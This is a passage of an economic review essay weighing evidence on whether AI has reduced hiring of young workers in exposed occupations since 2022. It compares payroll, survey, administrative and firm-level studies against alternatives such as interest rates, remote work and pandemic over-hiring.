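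Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the jobs most affected by interest rates are not the ones most exposed to AI. They use estimates by the economist Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Construction workers, for instance, are very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Across all occupations, those more exposed to AI tend to be slightly less sensitive to rates, which is why controlling for rate sensitivity hardly changes the gap.

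The reply is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries among the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

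Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, test the idea differently, using monthly unemployment insurance claims. They find that the difference in unemployment risk between exposed and less exposed occupations has moved closely with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When they leave the rate out of their model, the launch of ChatGPT seems to have had a large effect, but when they include it, the launch explains almost nothing more.

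That is good evidence against dating AI's impact to November 2022, but much weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. Rates were low until early 2022 and have been high for most of the period since, so anything else that changed in 2022 and lasted would show a similar correlation.

### Remote work

Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and get less help from colleagues, so they take longer to become useful. This gives firms more reason to hire experienced people instead. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken this effect for an effect of AI. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. When 683 occupations are ranked on these two measures, the rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

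Lambert and Schindler use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they consider AI exposure alone, the junior share of new hires falls by 1.6 percentage points more for each standard deviation of exposure. When they also include remote work, that figure drops to 0.45 points and is no longer statistically significant. The equivalent figure for remote work falls only from 1.9 points to 1.6 when they include both. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior workers, relative to construction carpenters.

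One objection is that remote work is measured better than AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by what employers offered in job postings in 2021 and 2022, while AI exposure is a rating of what the technology could do. Noise in that rating could make some of AI's effect look like an effect of remote work. In Lambert and Schindler's simulations, this happened less than 5% of the time, even when the rating contained as much noise as information. But the simulations covered only random errors, so they do not rule out that the rating consistently misses the jobs where firms have used AI.

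Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. From 2023 to 2025, these firms shifted away from junior staff by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than similar firms that had not advertised such jobs. They had no comparable measure of firms' actual AI use, so they could not test its effect in the same way. They do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

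The best evidence on the mechanism comes from a single Fortune 500 firm, described in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened. But it continued to prefer experienced recruits for teams spread across several locations. A slump or a new technology would not easily explain why the firm treated these teams differently from the others.

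Nationally, they find that unemployment among young graduates rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24 in occupations suited to remote work. In other occupations, the gap between younger and older graduates soon returned to normal. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the total rise in young graduates' unemployment over that period, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The period also ends before AI agents came into wide use.

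In the payroll data, remote work explains far less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap narrows only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also find a gap among jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of new hires when they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can.

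The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and define juniors by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data and define them by age. A 24-year-old hired as a "senior analyst" would count as junior only in the payroll data. Neither definition is clearly better, so remote work is still a plausible explanation for part of the decline.

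Remote work may also have helped AI affect entry-level hiring. The economist David Deming argues this in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on his blog, Forked Lightning. Remote work forced firms to put conversations and office routines into shared documents, support tickets and message threads, which software can read. It also let firms recruit experienced people who lived far away instead of training their own. Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that adopted remote-work technology in the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. If he is right, the effects of remote work and AI on entry-level hiring cannot be cleanly separated.

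### Why education halves the gap

Occupations that employ many graduates have done badly since 2022, and most of them are exposed to AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. This could mean that something other than AI hurt these occupations and explains part of the gap, or that AI hurt them and the adjustment hides part of its effect.

Education could be a separate cause. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or the pandemic may have disrupted their studies and left them less prepared for work. In either case, controlling for education removes a distortion, and 9.1 points is the better estimate.

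But if AI is best at codified knowledge, it will do the most damage in occupations that hire people for what they learned at university. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect, much as controlling for wet roads would hide the effect of rain on car accidents. In that case, 17.9 points is the better estimate.

The overlap between education and AI exposure makes it hard to separate their effects. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates, so few occupations have similar levels of education but very different exposure to AI. This is also why the standard error rises when Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the control.

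They therefore look separately at occupations with many graduates and those with few. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen by similar amounts regardless of exposure to AI, which is some evidence against the AI explanation. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment has fallen in the most exposed occupations and grown in the least exposed, which problems specific to graduates cannot easily explain.

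Frank and colleagues use university syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's courses overlapped with tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more overlap found their first job slightly faster, and earned slightly more if they went into occupations highly exposed to AI. This counts against the view that AI has made a degree obsolete, because these graduates should then have done worse, though students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

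### A growing supply of graduates

More graduates are looking for work, and employment has not kept up, according to EPI. More competition for the same number of jobs would raise graduate unemployment even if employers had not changed their hiring plans.

A larger supply of applicants cannot by itself explain the payroll results, though. Extra applicants should make entry-level jobs easier to fill and push down starting pay, so employment in exposed occupations should rise or at least hold steady. Instead it has fallen, and starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure.

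EPI's stronger argument is that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests a cause broader than AI, but it does not rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates.

### Over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, as people spent more time online. Postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Fortune (2025) reports that several chief executives and economists have argued that the boom left companies with overpaid staff in inflated positions, who stopped leaving once the market slowed. If so, those staff are holding jobs that might otherwise have gone to newcomers.

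This probably explains much of what happened to young programmers, but it is a poor explanation for the overall gap. Excluding computer occupations from the payroll data hardly changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. However, other industries may also have over-hired, and these exclusions don't account for that.

A tax change also affected some of the same companies. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the tax code required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Before the change, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers could report no profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only a fraction of those salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on money it had already spent.

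The timing fits, and the rule gave firms a reason to employ fewer developers. But Frank and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. The rule also gives firms no obvious reason to avoid hiring bookkeepers or receptionists, or to prefer a 40-year-old developer to a 23-year-old one.

There is less evidence for offshoring as an explanation. A firm that has learned to manage staff in another city can also manage them in another country, where salaries may be far lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this only indirectly. They find the gap even among jobs that people cannot do from home, which are also difficult to move abroad, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Measuring its contribution would require data on whom the same companies hired overseas.

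### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues find that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. In the 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles they examined, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, months before the release. These graduates were also getting fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests the job market was worsening broadly.

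The unemployment data are limited as evidence against the AI explanation, because insurance claims could miss most of an effect on beginners. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, and the payroll study finds that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The LinkedIn data include new graduates, but cover only jobs that started by December 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a pre-trend in their payroll data. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The researchers attribute the first 13 points of that loss to the end of the pandemic boom and count the other 17 as a new decline. They say the gap had returned to about its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. If exposed occupations had only been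 returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then, but it has continued for more than three years.

This answer is convincing against the idea that the whole decline is a correction of the boom, but less so for the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations were already losing ground in November 2022, and whatever was causing that may have continued after ChatGPT came out.

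The researchers largely accept this in their February 2026 note, where they attribute the fall before 2024 at least partly to factors other than AI. It is also more plausible that any effect of AI began later. Deming points out that only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024, and suggests looking for an effect from May 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code.

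Job postings give mixed evidence on the later period. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) finds little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand nationwide. But Dallas Fed economists find that Texas firms more exposed to AI had reduced their postings by about 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. Postings have also become a less reliable guide, because AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

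### Little hiring and little firing

Layoffs have stayed low since 2023, but hiring has slowed and fewer people are changing jobs. The share of workers quitting each month fell to 1.9% in August and October 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*. This suits people who already have a job but not those looking for one, because vacancies appear mainly when firms expand or somebody leaves. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, in the St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), argue that this is the main reason young people are struggling.

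A second article, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), estimates how much five factors contributed to the change in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and December 2025. Their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 percentage points. The shortage of job openings accounted for 2.9 points and growing demand for AI skills for 1.1, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Gen Z’s meager job prospects may not have AI to blame*. These two contributions add up to more than 3.5 points because other factors pushed unemployment down.

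The two effects are closer in size for recent graduates, whose unemployment rose by 2.0 points. In the model, fewer openings added 2.2 points and demand for AI skills added 1.7, while the contraction of manufacturing subtracted 1.6. There is no obvious reason why a shrinking manufacturing sector would lower graduate unemployment, so the precise figures deserve some caution.

The bigger problem is that Rodgers and Kassens measure AI by the number of postings that list AI skills, such as machine learning. An accounting firm that stops recruiting trainees because software prepares its accounts would not add to that number. Its missing vacancies would instead count in the model as part of the general shortage of openings. Employers do say that AI is one reason they are holding off on hiring, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), so the estimate of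 AI's effect could be much too low.

A general slowdown explains very well why beginners have suffered more than people who already have jobs, but it explains less clearly why beginners have suffered more in occupations exposed to AI. Later entry into work after a degree is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the payroll study finds a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

### Which explanations fit the age pattern and the timing

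A good explanation has to account for why employment has fallen for young workers but held up for workers over 35 in the same occupations, and why the gap in young workers' employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI was still growing in 2026.

| Explanation | Fits the age pattern? | Fits the continued widening? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Yes, if firms freeze hiring | Poorly, since rates have fallen from their peak |
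| Remote work | Yes | Only with a long delay |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Partly | Poorly |
| Section 174 tax change | No | Unclear |
| Offshoring | Only if junior work moves first | Possibly |
| More graduates | For unemployment, but not for the fall in jobs | Possibly |
| Disrupted education | Yes | Possibly |
| Little hiring and firing | Yes | Only if hiring keeps weakening more in exposed jobs |
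| AI | Yes, if it replaces codified knowledge | Yes, as AI improves and spreads |

The widening is informative because a single cut in hiring has most of its effect early. In the earlier example, a firm with 100 workers aged 22 to 25 had to hire 55 a year to replace those who left or turned 26. If it cuts hiring to 44 and 55% still leave or turn 26 each year, it has 89 young workers after one year, 84 after two, 82 after three and 81 after four. Fewer resignations would spread the decline over more years, but the largest falls would still come first.

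The actual shortfall grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly four years after interest rates began to rise. A one-off shock in 2022 would probably have added only one or two percentage points by then. Something seems to have kept weakening the hiring of beginners in exposed occupations relative to others.

Interest rates could still be part of the explanation. The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* argues that they are probably still high enough to slow the economy. That would help explain why hiring remains weak, but not why the gap kept growing as rates fell. Remote work also fits the timing poorly. Deming puts it at about a quarter of American working days in May 2026, far above the 5% of 2019 but well below its pandemic peak, so firms would have to be reacting very slowly to a change they made years ago.

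Disrupted education fits the timing better than either. Most people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 16 and 19 when schools closed in 2020, whereas many who were that age in November 2022 were already at university or had left it. If the closures did lasting harm, each new group of job seekers may be somewhat less prepared than the last. But for this to explain the weak hiring, employers would have to notice it mainly in jobs exposed to AI, including those that need no degree.

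## Government statistics, firm-level studies and evidence from other countries

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring across the United States, the gap in ADP's payroll records should also appear in independent data. It does appear in several other sources, but it is usually smaller or less certain. Studies of workers of all ages mostly find little or no effect. Studies that compare firms have conflicting results on whether companies that adopt AI hire more or fewer beginners.

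### Studies of workers of all ages

In the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues asked whether Americans' mix of occupations had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI was common at work. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed about the same, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

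The Yale researchers have kept tracking these measures. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in June 2026 they still found no major unemployment from AI and compared its impact so far to that of the early internet. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the measures are too coarse to show much about beginners, who are a small part of the workforce.

*AI and Jobs*, a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, the opposite of what displacement would produce. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that this finding generally held with other exposure scores. *AI and Jobs* dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the past year, in which the payroll gap kept growing.

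Unemployment figures by occupation also miss graduates who have never worked, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A thousand accounting graduates could spend a year looking for their first job without being counted as unemployed accountants.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) study only people whose jobs depend heavily on programming, about 3.7% of American workers. They chose coders because any effect of AI on employment should appear there first. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

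A slump in the technology industry could explain some of that slowdown, so they calculate how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. If an industry with 100 workers, 40 of them coders, shrinks to 90, the slump alone should leave 36 coders. If only 33 remain, something specific to coders explains the other three lost jobs. After accounting for industry trends in this way, coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release.

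Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs. Crane and Soto explicitly decline to say that AI eliminated these jobs. Many of those affected will have found other work, coder employment is still growing, and the calculation leaves out any jobs that higher productivity creates elsewhere. The result also often loses statistical significance when they widen or narrow the definition of a coder, and a statistical test dates the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

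They also convert the relative decline in an earlier version of the payroll study into a national number, about 475,000 jobs. That is similar to the total for coders mostly by coincidence, since the coder total covers every age and the 475,000 covers young workers in all highly exposed occupations.

### Too few young workers in the monthly survey

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory use the same household survey to study people aged 22 to 25. They score each occupation's exposure to AI by how much people use Claude for its tasks, giving full weight to use that automates work and half weight to use that complements it. They then compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% in jobs where people almost never use Claude.

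Unemployment among young workers in the exposed occupations has been flat, but fewer young people are starting new jobs in them. Since ChatGPT's release, the monthly rate at which they do so has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, and most of the difference appeared in 2024. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these hiring rates on 8 March 2026 because the labels of the two groups had been swapped. The 14% fall is only just statistically significant. The economists add that young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university, and that surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

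The result is so uncertain because the survey reaches few young workers. Among those aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted only 23 to 48 software developers, 30 to 63 customer service representatives and 17 to 41 home health aides in any month.

With 36 people in a sample, the typical random error in an estimate of their number is about one divided by the square root of 36, or 17%. A real fall of 20% would be very hard to tell from chance, and monthly swings of that size are common in the data. Combining months helps less than surveying new people would, because many of the answers come from the same households, which are surveyed for four months, left out for eight and then surveyed for four more. Combining occupations, as Anthropic did, helps more, but its result was still of borderline statistical significance.

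### Why the gap is larger in ADP's records

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is much larger, though it appears only once a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check their payroll results for 2022 to 2024. In the survey, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The margin of error runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so the true gap could be zero. ADP's records show a gap of 13.2 points over the same period, and sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between the two sources.

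The two sources agree on some industries and disagree on others. A negative number below means employment grew less in the most exposed jobs.

| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in survey (points) | Gap in ADP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
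| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

Industry mix explains little of the discrepancy. ADP's sample has more young people in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is widest, but weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the survey's industry shares instead of its own reduces their average only from about 13 points to 11.

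Education, health and public administration account for much more of the gap between the two national estimates, about eight of the 11 points by a rough calculation. In the survey, young people's employment in that sector rose by 13% in the most exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the least exposed. ADP's records show growth in both groups, and slightly more in the least exposed.

Some of the error may come from the survey. It weights each respondent to represent a certain number of people, and in 2024 the Census Bureau revised those weights to improve its estimates of immigration. The weights fell most for young people in the least exposed jobs, which could understate employment growth in those jobs and hide part of the gap. Without the weights, the national gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, which is still only about a third of ADP's figure.

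ADP's records could also exaggerate the national decline. They cover a fixed set of mostly large firms, so a young accountant who joins a new or small firm instead of a large one counts as a missing job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against applying their figures to the whole economy. The 19% shortfall is probably roughly accurate for office industries such as finance, where both sources show a large gap, but not for the country as a whole.

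### Government employment records

Administrative records avoid the problems of small samples and of relying on one payroll company's customers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link workers to employers. It groups people aged 22 to 24 by industry and state, and ranks the groups by exposure to AI.

In the most exposed fifth of these groups, young people's statistically adjusted employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause of the decline was a drop in hiring, as in the payroll study, and the pattern appears in most sectors. Pay growth for young workers slowed slightly in the most exposed industries.

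Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while the numbers of jobs and hires stay lower than before. For example, a firm with 100 young workers that hires ten a quarter has a hiring rate of 10%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires nine a quarter, its rate is again about 10%.

This is the best confirmation that the payroll pattern is not specific to ADP, but it is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The records do not include occupations, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed. Hiring also fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any firms were using it. Some employers may have held back in anticipation, but an earlier cause would explain the immediate fall at least as well. Tucker finds some signs that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimates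 that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that do not

All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. A more direct approach is to compare the change in hiring at firms that began using AI with the change at firms that did not. This difference-in-differences method assumes that hiring would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

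*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) applies this method to online résumés and job advertisements covering about 285,000 American firms. It identifies adopters by searching the advertisements for "integrator" roles, jobs whose purpose is to build generative AI into the firm's work. After adoption, junior employment at adopting firms fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline came from slower hiring rather than more departures, and was concentrated in exposed occupations.

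That finding closely matches the payroll results and links them to firms that were definitely working with AI. But the method identifies only firms that advertise for a specialist, so a company that buys every employee a chatbot subscription counts as a non-adopter. This would make the measured effect too small. The estimate could also be too large, because companies that hire AI integrators may be reorganising in other ways.

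Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, and Klein Teeselink raise the general objection in *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) that firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms anyway. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, the paper adds that researchers measure adoption poorly, that firms may change their hiring before they adopt, and that adoption can affect other firms, which may hire the graduates adopters turn away.

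### An experiment with GitHub Copilot

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, a journal article based on LinkedIn and GitHub data, finds that firms that adopt the programming assistant are about 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because they hire more beginners. Taken at face value, this supports Altman, but research on Copilot shows that such simple comparisons can be misleading.

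Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, initially find a similar result. Among 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub's business software, adopting Copilot is associated with having 1.8% more software engineers. But the adopters were already growing faster. Between 2021 and 2022, before Copilot's business version existed, they increased their software engineering staff by 15.6%, compared with 10.3% at the other firms.

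To get round this, the researchers use the dates on which the firms' existing GitHub contracts were due for review. The firms had agreed these dates before the business version of Copilot launched in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. A firm with a review in March therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than a firm with one in December, for reasons that had nothing to do with its hiring plans.

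A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their hiring of technical staff was about 8% lower. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the roughly one-fifth of firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Dividing the fall in hiring (0.087 on a logarithmic scale) by 0.193 gives 0.45, or a 36% drop at those firms. For junior software engineers, the estimated drop is about 45%. Separations did not change.

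The details are consistent with an effect of AI. Hiring did not fall for juniors who maintain systems and infrastructure, a job that involves less coding. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts at the same firms did not fall either, though it probably would have if the contract reviews had coincided with general cost-cutting. One of the researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and has no obvious interest in finding that Copilot reduces jobs for beginners.

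The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, with a plausible range of 3% to 65% for technical hiring and 1% to 85% for junior software engineers. The estimates also apply only to firms that adopted because of a review, and mostly to 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. People these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

Raymond and Dillon find no detectable change in the total number of technical staff after a year, but the large fall in hiring could still have reduced that number by too little to detect. These firms hire about 2.5% of their workforce a month, so hiring 36% fewer people for a full year would shrink the technical staff by about a tenth. Since only a fifth of firms adopted because of the review, the average reduction across all reviewed firms would be about 2%.

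### What firms say about their own employment

Most executives report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney and colleagues, analyses the Census Bureau's survey, in which nearly all firms also reported no change in employment.

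These surveys have the advantage that their respondents make the decisions. But the questions are about total employment, so many executives at the firms that adopted Copilot could honestly have reported no change while their junior hiring fell.

### Evidence from other countries

The best-known foreign study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their earnings and hours did not change noticeably. It linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of pay and hours. The estimates rule out average effects on either of more than a percent or two.

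Denmark's records make this study much more precise than any based on the American household survey. However, its main results concern people who already had a job, and they only go up to 2024. They fit the American finding that AI has not pushed many people out of work, but they do not measure how many beginners were never hired.

The British evidence is closer to the payroll study's results. *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI cut employment by about 4.5% relative to other firms, and junior positions by about 5.8%. The two figures are close, so they are weaker evidence of a problem specific to beginners than the American results are. The study also measures exposure to AI rather than adoption, so another shock to British office work could produce the same pattern.

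*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro et al., 2026) found that EU firms that adopted AI became more productive without reducing employment in the short run. Like the surveys of executives, this result concerns whole firms, not their youngest staff. There is still little evidence on young workers outside the United States, and none of these three studies covers the spread of AI agents in 2026.

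### Why studies that find nothing and studies that find a decline can both be right

| Study | Data | Comparison | Effect on young workers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | US household survey | Occupations before and after ChatGPT | Little sign of change at any age | Too coarse to detect changes among beginners |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | US household survey | More and less exposed occupations | Main result covers all ages | Leaves out people who have never worked |
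| Crane and Soto | US household survey | Coders and their industries | Not measured | Sensitive to the definition of a coder |
| Anthropic | US household survey | More and less exposed occupations | 14% fewer job starts, unemployment flat | Small sample |
| Tucker | US employment records | More and less exposed industries | Employment down 12% | No occupations; decline began very early |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US résumés and job advertisements | Adopters and other firms | Sharp fall in junior employment | Firms choose to adopt |
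| *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* | LinkedIn and GitHub | Adopters and other firms | More entry-level hiring | Growing firms may adopt first |
| Raymond and Dillon | GitHub contracts and LinkedIn | Earlier and later contract reviews | Junior software hiring down about 45% | Very wide margin of error |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Executives' own assessment | Not measured | Asks about total employment |
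| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and records | Chatbot users and non-users | Main result covers all ages | Covers people already in work |
| Klein Teeselink | British firms | More and less exposed firms | Junior positions down 5.8% | Measures exposure, not adoption |

Many of these results are compatible because young workers are such a small group. According to Crane and Soto, people aged 22 to 25 make up about 7.6% of the American workforce, or 76 in every 1,000 workers. In ADP's records, for every 100 young workers in 2022, the more exposed occupations have about 12 fewer than if they had kept pace. Even if that were true of the whole country, only about nine jobs per 1,000 workers would be missing.

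A change that small, spread over more than three years, would hardly alter the national mix of occupations. It would raise overall unemployment by less than one percentage point even if none of the nine found other work or went back to university, and most presumably did one or the other. A study that finds almost no change among all workers and one that finds a serious decline among beginners could therefore both be correct.

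Firm-level studies and national statistics can differ for a similar reason. If firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers, but the people they turn away find jobs at other firms, a comparison of firms will show a large effect and national statistics will show none. Those young people may still be worse off, for instance if they get less training or lower pay.

Neither argument explains why the estimates from ADP's records and the American Community Survey differ by 11 percentage points. Both estimates cover people aged 22 to 25 over the same two years and use the same exposure scores, so at least one must be a poor measure of what happened to young workers nationally.

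## New firms, new kinds of job, and how young people adapt

ADP's payroll records are a poor test of Altman's more hopeful claims because they leave out the self-employed and recently founded firms. Other sources show that Americans are filing a record number of applications to start businesses, and young people many more than before, but hardly any of these sources show whether the applicants earn a living. In the past, new kinds of work have tended to go to young graduates but have spread slowly.

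### What a business application counts

Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, Fore reports. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* defines an application as a request, made mainly for business purposes, for a tax number called an Employer Identification Number. Applicants need not plan to employ anyone. Many apply for side projects, companies set up for tax reasons or ventures that never get going, according to Founder Reports' *How Many Businesses Are Started Each Year?*

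The bureau also projects how many applications will lead to a firm that pays wages. The table gives the figures from *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026) as rates per 1,000 applications.

| Applications filed in December 2025 | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Have features that often lead to hiring, such as incorporation | 311 |
| Give a date for paying the first wages | 74 |
| Projected to become employers within a year | 61 |
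| Projected to become employers within two years | 82 |

At these rates, the 5.7 million applications of 2025 would produce about 350,000 employers within a year. More applications do not necessarily mean more employers. People filed 534,947 applications in September 2026, about 8% more than in December, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projects that 29,022 of them will become employers within a year, about 5% fewer than for December's applications. The exact changes mean little, because the bureau had scheduled a revision of its data between the two releases and an outage at the tax office affected December's applications. Still, these figures show no sign of a boom in firms that hire.

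Even those projections may be too high. In January 2026 the bureau had actual one-year counts only for applications filed up to December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. It estimates all later figures with a statistical model, presumably based on how earlier applicants behaved. If founders now use AI instead of hiring a first employee, the model will predict too many new employers.

The formation figures also leave out new businesses without employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. A designer who earns $90,000 a year working alone appears in the data only as an application, as does someone who never finds a client. These statistics therefore cannot show whether AI lets more people support themselves without a team, which is the more interesting part of Altman's claim.

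### Young founders and one-person firms

More young people seem to be starting businesses or side projects. Research by Babson College, cited in International Business Times' *More Gen Zs are Ditching Entry-Level Jobs to Start Businesses* (2026), found that roughly 23% of Americans between 18 and 34 had one in 2025, up from 19% four years earlier. The article also cites the payroll company Gusto, which found that Generation Z (people born from about 1997 on) started 9% of new businesses in 2025, while Baby Boomers started 5%. It was the first year that Generation Z started more businesses than Baby Boomers.

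The Gusto comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Every year more of Generation Z reaches adulthood and more Boomers retire, so Generation Z was bound to overtake them eventually. Generation Z made up roughly a sixth of American adults in 2025, so 9% is still well below their share of the population.

Generation Z filed 66% more business applications in June 2026 than a year earlier, far ahead of the growth in other generations, according to Bank of America Institute research in CBS News' *Entrepreneurship is booming in the U.S. Gen Zers are leading the way*. Ageing cannot explain this rise, because one more year of 18-year-olds would have added about a tenth at most to its applications. LinkedIn's *Founder Surge as Nearly Half of Americans and Two-Thirds of Gen Z* reports that the number of members adding "Founder" to their profiles has risen by 125% since 2022, and by 275% in Generation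 Z. LinkedIn describes the second figure as a surge in new businesses, but members can add the title for free and without having any customers.

These numbers also do not distinguish people who turned down a job from people who could not get one. Some of the young workers missing from ADP's payrolls may now be working for themselves. If so, the payroll study overstates how many have been left without work. Tax records of self-employed people's earnings by age would help to settle this, but they usually take a couple of years to appear.

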